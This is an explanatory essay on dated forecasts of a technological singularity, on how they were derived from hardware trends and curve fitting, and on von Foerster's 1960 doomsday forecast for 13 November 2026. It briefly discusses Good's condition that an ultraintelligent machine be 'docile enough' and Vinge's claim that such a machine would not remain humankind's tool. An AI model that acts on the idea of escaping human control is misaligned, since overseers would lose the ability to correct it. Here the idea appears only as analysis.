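# Predictions of a technological singularity between 2017 and 2030, and the idea of an event horizon after which AI cannot be stopped

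## What does "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in which intelligence greater than any human's makes the world change too fast, or become too strange, for present models of it to hold. Most writers expect that intelligence to be artificial, though some also count people who have enhanced their own minds. Writers and researchers have made such predictions since the 1960s, and many of their dates fall between 2017 and 2030. The idea of an "event horizon" often accompanies these predictions. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return. Writers on AI use the phrase to mean either a limit on what anyone can predict or a point after which people could no longer change the outcome of AI development.

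Mathematicians brought the word "singularity" to the subject. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word more narrowly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge the essential event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways to create such intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

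Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in use, some of which conflict. One is accelerating change. Another is the inflexion point, when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Two people could therefore agree on the year of the singularity but expect opposite things to happen after it.

### The mathematical singularity

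A mathematical function has a singularity where it stops behaving regularly. In the kind relevant here, a quantity grows without limit as time approaches a fixed date. Suppose something doubles in one year, then in half a year, then in a quarter of a year, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. The formula 1/(2 − t), with t in years, grows this way from t = 0 and has no value at t = 2.

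Exponential growth is different, although people often confuse the two. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. A quantity that doubles yearly is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but it is still finite at every date. An exponential curve also has no special point. From anywhere on the curve, it looks nearly flat behind and nearly vertical ahead, so nobody can find the date of a singularity from its shape. Anyone who dates one from exponential growth has to choose a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power for a certain amount of money, and calculate when the curve crosses it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil holds that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which would make growth much faster but still finite at every date.

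Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who found that plausible, and he complained that the word "singularity" had led readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. In his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge compared the technological singularity to a place in mathematics where some regularity is lost, whether or not anything becomes infinite there. He also compared it to a place in physics where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The objection that nothing grows forever therefore doesn't apply to Vinge, but it is a better objection to forecasters who fit a curve with a true singularity to historical data, because their date is the point where the curve becomes infinite.

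### Good's argument

The most influential reason for expecting a singularity comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Alan Turing had already warned in 1951 that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) added a mechanism. His argument runs as follows.

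1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

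The third step is stronger than it may look. If people could design the original machine, a far better designer should be able to improve on it, unless people had reached the limit of what is possible on their first attempt. The fourth step needs more support than Good gives it, because even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may be small or slow. If each round brings a smaller gain and takes more effort, the sequence can continue forever without an explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot establish that. It depends on how research progress actually changes when researchers get better. The argument also doesn't show how or when the original machine could be built.

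Good famously concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". An article at Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. Sandberg's survey, for example, ends the quotation with a full stop just before it. Without the condition, Good seems to promise an end to human labour, but his conclusion depends on controlling the machine, a problem he does not solve in the passage. The solution he hints at is somewhat circular, because people must already have enough control over the machine to get an honest explanation of how to control it.

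Good still supported building an ultraintelligent machine, and he opens his paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on its early construction. Vinge, who quotes the proviso in full, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but avoided its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

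### The vocabulary of forecasts

Good's single argument has since split into several terms, and forecasts use all of them.

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some define it as matching people across a range of tasks, others as matching them at practically everything. Authors who agree about the technology can therefore predict different dates, because a looser definition is met sooner.

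*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good meant by "ultraintelligent". Vinge distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are equivalent to human minds but run faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which are qualitatively better. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, and asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

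*Recursive self-improvement*, which Good describes in his third and fourth steps, is the process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid, accelerating rise in capability that this process would cause if its returns were high enough. A company whose AI helps build the next AI is already engaged in recursive self-improvement, but this may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

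*Takeoff* is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made its length a central question of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, phrases the question as how long it will take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. Writers call a takeoff fast or slow (or "hard" or "soft") depending on its length. Vinge's 2005 slides illustrate the range, though he was timing the whole passage through the singularity. In them, a soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard one might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. A takeoff's length is separate from its starting date, so a forecaster can consistently expect human-level AI very soon and superintelligence decades later.

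### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get critics to agree on what they were criticising. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Bostrom was one of them. He thought "the singularity" covered at least three distinct claims, which he named as follows:

- *Verticality*: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
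- *Superintelligence*: someone creates artificial intelligence superior to human intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*: there is a point beyond which people can predict practically nothing.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but some could be true without the others. Superintelligence might arrive without verticality if factories, experiments and laws still moved slowly. Bostrom asked whether, if verticality and superintelligence came true but unpredictability did not, people should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. He regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people stop talking past each other.

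Of the three claims, Bostrom wanted to remove unpredictability from the definition. A year earlier, Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list post, had objected that it makes the singularity relative to the observer, since anyone who could make a meaningful prediction about the future would have no singularity, however wildly everything else was accelerating. In his 1998 comment he added that if knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, nobody has any reason to try to make it go well, because nobody can tell what present actions will lead to. He also thought some knowledge was possible. Superintelligent agents in competition with each other should show some of the behaviour that economics expects of rational agents, and a superintelligence whose makers had made no serious mistake would have the values they gave it. These objections did not come from doubt about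 the machines themselves, as Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Vinge softened his position. *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998) quotes his reply that verticality is "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. In a later message, included in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He wrote that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This is a much weaker claim than saying that such progress would be unknowable. Hanson was still exasperated, and wrote that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get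 superhumans".

The controversy is mostly about timing, as Hanson pointed out. He argued that most thoughtful people would grant that over a billion years technology may produce superhuman minds and a world that is hard to imagine now. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

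In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted believers in a singularity into schools. His short essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separates a modest "core" claim from a "strong" claim in each school.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
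| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can tell what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and capability surges to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

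The strong claim about an intelligence explosion borrows its logic from nuclear chain reactions. Growth runs away only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. If the average is 0.9, the chain stops after about ten improvements in total. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred, and growth continues until something outside the loop limits it.

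Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can predict a world run by superhuman minds. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress would speed up once the researchers thought at the speed of transistors, and the old curve would be far too low. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though the example doesn't cover this, because saying that superhuman minds will improve rapidly until they reach physical limits is a prediction about what they will do.

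The conflict matters because popular accounts often take the exact date from one school, the unknowability from another and the speed from the third. The three core claims are compatible, but no one can consistently defend the full combination, which sets a precise date for an unknowable event and extends smooth curves through an explosion. It is also doubtful that Vinge held the strong version of his own school's view by then, given what he had conceded to Hanson in 1998.

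### Why a date needs an event

According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, people have used the term "singularity" inconsistently, and researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) no longer use it much. Philosophers who still argue about it tend to define it first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad requires any such hypothesis to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history, so a prediction that gives only a year does not qualify.

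Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and, according to a reference page on the forum LessWrong, the singularity in 2045. The claim that "Kurzweil predicts the singularity by 2029" therefore puts his date sixteen years too early. If a machine did match people at nearly all intellectual work in 2029, Kurzweil would be right about human-level AI, but his singularity would still be an open question. Vinge would have called the singularity imminent at that point, because he expected superhuman minds to follow shortly after the first human-level ones. Someone who accepts the strong form of the intelligence explosion would find a sixteen-year gap hard to believe. Vinge's 2005 slides accordingly list Kurzweil among those who expect a soft takeoff.

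## Where do the dates 2017 and 2030 come from?

Vinge named the year 2030 in an essay on the singularity that he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The year 2017 has no such clear origin. Vinge and many other early forecasters got their dates by estimating the computing power of a human brain and working out when computers would match it.

### Vinge's window

In the abstract of his essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the body, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. A forecaster who keeps saying "in thirty years" can never be proved wrong. Vinge therefore gave calendar years to avoid this "relative-time ambiguity" and let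 readers check his prediction.

Good's forecasts support Platt's point. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected human-level AI in 1993, give or take a decade, according to *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue of forecasts by the research group AI Impacts.

Vinge wrote "I'll be surprised" about dates outside his window, but he didn't give a probability. The window covers the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of his four routes, not just AI. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI, and that the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

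Vinge relied mainly on the trend in computer hardware, which he said had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Three of his four routes depended largely on this trend. He also reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware parity, meaning a computer with as much raw computing power as a brain, was ten to forty years away, which gives a range of 2002 to 2032. Vinge's window lies just inside this range, though he doesn't say he derived it from the workshop's estimate.

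Vinge's range is hard to reconcile with the late end of Moravec's. Vinge expected software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware didn't match the brain until 2032, the last year in Moravec's range, those machines would come later still, after Vinge's upper bound of 2030. For Vinge's range to hold, either hardware had to match the brain well before 2030 or one of the other routes had to produce superhuman intelligence by then.

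### The search for 2017

The date 2017 may come from a remark by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Armstrong (2012) urged forecasters to widen their error bars. An audience member asked whether he meant that AGI would come later than people commonly think. Armstrong replied that the uncertainty should grow in both directions, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow, and added that "my current 80 percent estimate is something like 5 to 100 years". He also said that the estimate was not fully formalised. Counting from 2012, the lower end of that range is 2017.

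Armstrong's range of five to a hundred years from 2012 runs from 2017 to 2112, though he named neither year. An 80% range leaves a 20% chance that AGI arrives outside it. If he meant to divide that chance equally between the two ends, he gave AGI about a one-in-ten chance of arriving before 2017. Quoting 2017 without 2112 therefore makes a very uncertain estimate look like a bold forecast.

Armstrong justified such a wide range by pointing to forecasts for whole-brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer. He thought these were the best available timelines because forecasters had divided the problem into separate steps. His colleague Sandberg had simulated the possible dates under three scenarios, and the results spanned the entire century. Armstrong argued that less careful forecasts should be at least as uncertain.

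The remark spread through Wikipedia. A blog post, *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics*, reproduces an older version of the Wikipedia text, which quotes the remark alongside a claim that the median expert prediction of AGI was 2040. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes the collection of forecasts behind Armstrong's talk, 2040 was the mean and 2030 was the median. A few very late dates pull the mean upwards. AI Impacts later corrected the data and cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, which moved the mean to 2046 and left the median at 2030, the same year as Vinge's upper bound.

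The year 2017 also appears in a 1988 forecast by David Waltz, who wrote an essay on the prospects for building truly intelligent machines for *Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. According to AI Impacts' summary, Waltz predicted that human-level hardware would exist in 2017 and that human-level AI might take another twenty years, which would be about 2037. AI Impacts also lists a 2007 prediction by Peter Voss that human-level AI would take less than ten years and probably less than five, which makes 2017 the latest date he expected.

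Armstrong, Waltz and Voss each give a way to arrive at 2017, but none proposed a range from 2017 to 2030. There is also no evidence that a later writer combined one of their dates with Vinge's, so the origin of 2017 as a lower bound cannot be established.

### Reading a date off the hardware trend

In the hardware method, the forecaster estimates how much computing a brain does, extends the trend in how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, and finds the year when the trend reaches that estimate.

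One of the two main ways people have estimated the brain's computing power is to count its parts. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil starts with about 100 billion neurons and an average of 1,000 connections for each. If all 100 trillion connections compute at once, at about 200 calculations per second each, the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He estimated that the Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer that could process 128 million connection computations per second, was 150 million times slower than the brain. Closing that gap would take about 27 doublings in computer speed.

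The other way is to scale up from a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* describes Berglas's 2008 argument of this kind. Speech recognition by computer was approaching human ability, and the task seems to need about 0.01% of the brain's volume. If the rest of the brain works in a similar way, matching all of it would take about 10,000 times as much computing as speech recognition. Moravec scaled up in a related way, by comparing the computers of his day with animals whose brains seemed equally powerful.

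In 1998, for example, Moravec put the computing power of the human brain at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A good personal computer that year ran at roughly 1,000 MIPS, so personal computers would have to become 100,000 times faster to match the brain, which requires 16.6 doublings. They would get there near 2015 if their speed doubled every twelve months, near 2023 if it doubled every eighteen months, and near 2031 if it doubled every twenty-four months.

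The starting point hardly matters. If the computer of 1998 managed only 500 MIPS, it needs one more doubling, which adds one or two years. The doubling time matters much more, since it moves the answer by sixteen years in this example, and people have quoted all three values as "Moore's Law". The estimate of the brain also makes a difference. Kurzweil's figure is about 200 times Moravec's, if one treats a calculation and an instruction as the same thing, which is only roughly right. The same starting computer then gives these dates:

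| Estimate of the brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 per second | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 per second | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

Both estimates and all three doubling times look reasonable, but the resulting dates span 32 years. A forecaster who gives a single year from this method has chosen one estimate and one doubling time.

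### The forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Moravec's own dates moved much later. In 1978, according to AI Impacts, he projected that hardware equivalent to a human brain would be cheaply available in ten years, and that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear then if software kept pace. By 1988, when he published *Mind Children*, he expected robots to evolve into a new series of artificial species from around 2030 to 2040, according to Wikipedia's summary of the book. These are different events, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but they are more than forty years apart. Vinge thought that hardware had kept to a steady curve throughout, so a slowdown in computing can't explain most of the shift.

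Kurzweil's forecast has been steadier. According to the publisher's text in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he first predicted in *The Singularity is Near* (2005) that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. AI Impacts describes the 2005 forecast as mostly hardware extrapolation, combined with a belief that the understanding needed for software was also growing exponentially. In 2011, according to Wikipedia, he told *Time* magazine that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain by the mid-2020s and that human-level computers would follow by the end of the decade. His account of where the software would come from therefore added a second exponential trend, in neuroscience, which is much harder to measure than the price of a chip.

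He dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to significantly exceed all human brainpower combined. This is a much higher threshold than matching one brain.

Yudkowsky's early forecasts added feedback to the trend in computer hardware. His essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, which AI Impacts dates to 1996, presented a calculation that pointed to a singularity in 2021. But in a passage from the essay that Hanson quoted in his 1998 exchange with Finney and colleagues, computers reach human equivalence around 2035. They then take over the research on computer speed and need two years to double it. Because they now think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals keep halving and add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite computing power. With a start in 2035, this would happen in 2039,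 eighteen years later than the 2021 date in the AI Impacts catalogue.

When Hanson criticized this argument, Yudkowsky said he had written it to illustrate positive feedback, not as a realistic scenario. He agreed that nothing justified assuming the old doubling time would continue indefinitely. He called the projection pessimistic because it included only speed and left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought.

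He replaced it with a much bolder estimate. He thought that with a brain's worth of computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an intelligence with superhuman technological and scientific abilities running within five years. He expected a singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power, a substantial fraction of the 1998 Internet, he thought he could do it in ten years. "We passed the point of no return in 1996," he wrote, meaning that humanity already had the resources it needed. He based the estimate only on confidence in his own ability, not on a trend or measurement, so it is much harder to check than the curve he had disowned.

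Other people used hardware too. This table adds to the forecasts above some that AI Impacts lists as resting largely on hardware:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1978 | About 1988, if software kept pace |
| Waltz | 1988 | Hardware in 2017, AI perhaps twenty years later |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 |
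| Marcus Hutter | 2012 | Not much later than the 2030s |
| Kevin Drum | 2013 | Around 2040 |
| Richard Sutton | 2015 | 50% chance by 2040 |

Most of these dates fall within a few decades of each other, but the forecasters all extended the same trend in computing. If that trend stopped, or if hardware turned out not to be the obstacle, they would probably all be wrong. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent forecasts would be.

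### How much computing does a brain do?

The participants in the 1992 workshop disagreed about this far more than Moravec and Kurzweil did. Vinge reports that one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than people generally believed, which might leave the same computers short by a factor of ten billion.

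On an exponential trend, each extra factor of ten adds only 3.3 doublings, or about five years when the doubling time is eighteen months. This makes the method attractive, because a forecaster can be wrong about the brain by a factor of ten and still get roughly the right decade. But a disagreement as large as the one at the workshop moves the date by decades. With the same doubling time, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in fifteen years, around 2007, and a gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in fifty years, around 2042.

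Vinge conceded that if the larger gap was real, there might never be a singularity, because hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips is more complicated to design than the last, and he thought progress would stall if people failed to automate the design work. The result would be very powerful machines that never "wake up". Extrapolating the hardware trend therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding ways to improve hardware, and a longer extrapolation assumes they will do so for longer.

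### Hardware does not supply software

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power would only give the date when a sufficiently powerful computer exists. Somebody would still have to work out what to run on it. Armstrong distinguished between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, such as making the next Michael Bay blockbuster, and earlier films show roughly how long that takes. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would need insight, and nobody can say when that will come. Moore's Law is mostly grind. Armstrong complained that many forecasters go from "Moore's Law" to "hence AGI", which gives a date for the hardware but skips the harder problem of the software.

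The better hardware forecasters added an assumption about how long software would lag behind hardware, which can't be worked out from the trend in hardware prices. Their assumptions, listed in AI Impacts' catalogue, differ widely. Moravec in 1978 made his date conditional on software keeping pace. Waltz allowed about twenty years. Hutter expected software not to lag far behind, and Sutton gave it an even chance of arriving within a decade of sufficient hardware.

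In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, estimated that a general theory of intelligence would take one to fifty years to find. He allowed another ten to fifteen years to build a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in some technical professions, which puts its arrival between 1996 and 2050. This range is less quotable than "2029", but it better reflects what anyone could know about the missing theory.

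Armstrong's objection is weaker if AI software comes from the "false starts and experimentation" that Vinge expected. Cheap computing lets researchers try more ideas, so faster computers should bring the insight sooner. Hardware could then be a reasonable guide to the decade, though not to a particular year, and a forecaster would still need evidence that progress was limited by how many experiments researchers could run. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in a paper also called *How We're Predicting AI*, found that experts' dated predictions looked much like everyone else's.

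### Hanson's challenge to the timing

Hardware trends can at most indicate when the machines will arrive. In 1998 Hanson pressed Vinge on the rapid transformation that was supposed to follow. Vinge had argued by analogy that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run simulations in their heads, and that machines running those simulations even faster should produce a similar jump.

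Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He raised two objections, measuring progress as economists do, for example by growth in world product. First, growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years until a century ago, although the processors involved were human brains, which ran no faster. Second, computers became enormously faster over the last century, but growth hardly accelerated. He added that even if faster processors do speed up progress, Vinge would still need to say by how much.

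Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the mailing list that hosted the debate, defended Vinge. He suggested that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to show up in growth figures, but that they would dominate that total within a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. If total computing power were what mattered, and it kept growing at its current rate, he reckoned the economy might double every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney's reply weakens Hanson's second objection, since a technology can be too small to affect the economy for a long time and then matter a great deal, but it doesn't supply the missing relationship between computing and progress.

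Vinge's answer, which Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, didn't supply it either. Besides making the two modest claims to which he had reduced his position, he sorted the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Five years after publishing his window, he called it "really foolish" to bet, but he ranked some scenarios by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which great numbers of small networked processes do the computing. The second was no singularity, because people never get beyond current software engineering and fail to manage complexity. He gave no probabilities and no new dates.

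Hanson concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how fast change would follow, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". This is harsh about the timing, since Vinge had given dates and reasons in 1993, but fair about the speed of the change, for which he had offered only analogies.

Earlier that year, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had reached his own date by modelling economic growth since 10,000 BC, without estimating the power of a brain. He distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which people's preference for having things now rather than later limits the return on investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested to him that the economy might switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half, around 2150.

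## Can a singularity be dated by fitting a curve?

Like Hanson, other forecasters have taken a date from historical data instead of computer hardware. They fit a curve to world population, economic output or a list of major events, and if the curve becomes infinite at some date, they take that date as the singularity. The best-known forecast of this kind gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, so the forecast can be compared with what happened.

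### How growth can reach infinity

Let N be the size of something that grows, such as a population. In exponential growth, N rises by the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises in proportion to N, so a population twice as large has twice the growth rate. As an equation, with a as a constant, this is

dN/dt = aN².

The equation is easier to solve for 1/N than for N, because 1/N simply falls by the same amount, a, every year. A straight line that slopes downwards must reach zero at some date. If that date is T, then 1/N = a(T − t), which gives

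N = K/(T − t), where K = 1/a.

When 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. A simple test for hyperbolic growth is to plot 1/N against time and see whether the points form a straight line. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, did this for world population and found a nearly straight line from 1800 to 2000.

The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so the quantity is growing at 1% a year a hundred years before T and at 10% a year ten years before T. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay has the same pattern, with doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on all fitting within four years. Solomonoff had published this version of the argument in 1985.

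The result depends on how much less time each doubling takes than the last. If the first takes two years and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, they all fit within twenty years, compared with four years if each takes half as long. If the intervals shrink to a month and then stop shrinking, growth is exponential from then on and never becomes infinite. We can't tell from the algebra whether the returns to AI research are high enough to keep the intervals shrinking.

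A more general formula allows for weaker or stronger feedback:

N = K/(T − t)^k.

Here the growth rate is proportional to N raised to the power 1/k. With k = 1, this is the simple hyperbola. A larger k means weaker feedback, but N becomes infinite at T however large k is. A forecaster who fits this formula has to estimate K, k and T from the same data.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied the general formula to world population. The journal *Science* published their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", on 4 November 1960.

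Population models often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions and develop better technology, which lets it grow faster. They compared humanity to a single player in a game against nature.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the constants that fitted them best:

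N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent was close to one, so the curve is almost the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7%.

The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, or 2021 to 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error covers only the uncertainty in the formula's constants, not the chance that population would stop following the formula, as it later did.

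On the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted, population had doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it had to double infinitely many times in the 69 years that were left. They thought their extrapolation was modest, since it went only 4% beyond their last observation in years counted from the time of Christ. The formula also fails when run backwards, because it puts the date when the world had one inhabitant at about 200 billion years ago. They acknowledged that no astronomer thought the universe was anywhere near that old.

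It is unclear how seriously the authors meant the forecast. The paper's subtitle makes it conditional, with population approaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". They also proposed avoiding this with a "peoplo-stat", which would control population as a thermostat controls temperature, by cutting the birth rate to about half. Many commentators took the paper as tongue-in-cheek, according to the historian Alan MacEachern's SciTechDaily article *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography kept citing the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value.

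### How population left the curve

The formula gives a population for every date before 2026.87, so people could check it long before the final day:

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Mid-1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Late 2016 | 18 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

For the first three decades, the formula's forecasts were too low. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to MacEachern, population fell behind the forecast around 1993. World population had reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

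The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. By 2020 it was below 1%, as the Ukrainian site bzh.life reports in *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав*. To match the formula, the growth rate had to be only about 1.6% in 1963 but more than 15% in 2020, which no human population could reach by having children. Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that to keep up with the formula, the population would have had to double every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

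Population grew faster than the formula required in the early 1960s, so the total stayed ahead of the forecast for decades. Someone who compared only the totals in 1987 could reasonably have thought the forecast was succeeding, although the growth rate had been below its peak for more than twenty years. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, so a lasting fall in that rate is a much earlier sign of failure than a shortfall in the total. The same test works for any later forecast that relies on hyperbolic growth.

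Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK lists better access to contraception, more education and employment for women, and urbanisation among the causes. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a cut of roughly that size, but it happened without a peoplo-stat. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

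### What people wrote when the day came

The headline of Euronews' *Doomsday study's prediction of the end of the world on 13 November* (2026) said, a day early, that the prediction "fails". Most coverage was lighthearted, but several experts tried to explain what had gone wrong.

In a *Science* article summarised by Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall credited von Foerster with a valid description of faster-than-exponential growth, but faulted him for turning temporary demographic changes into timeless universal laws. The same Tiroler Tageszeitung article quotes the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who told the Austria Press Agency that the model agrees extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. According to the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*,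 Cohen told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture was correct at exactly the moment it stopped being correct, because the growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, though nobody knew it yet.

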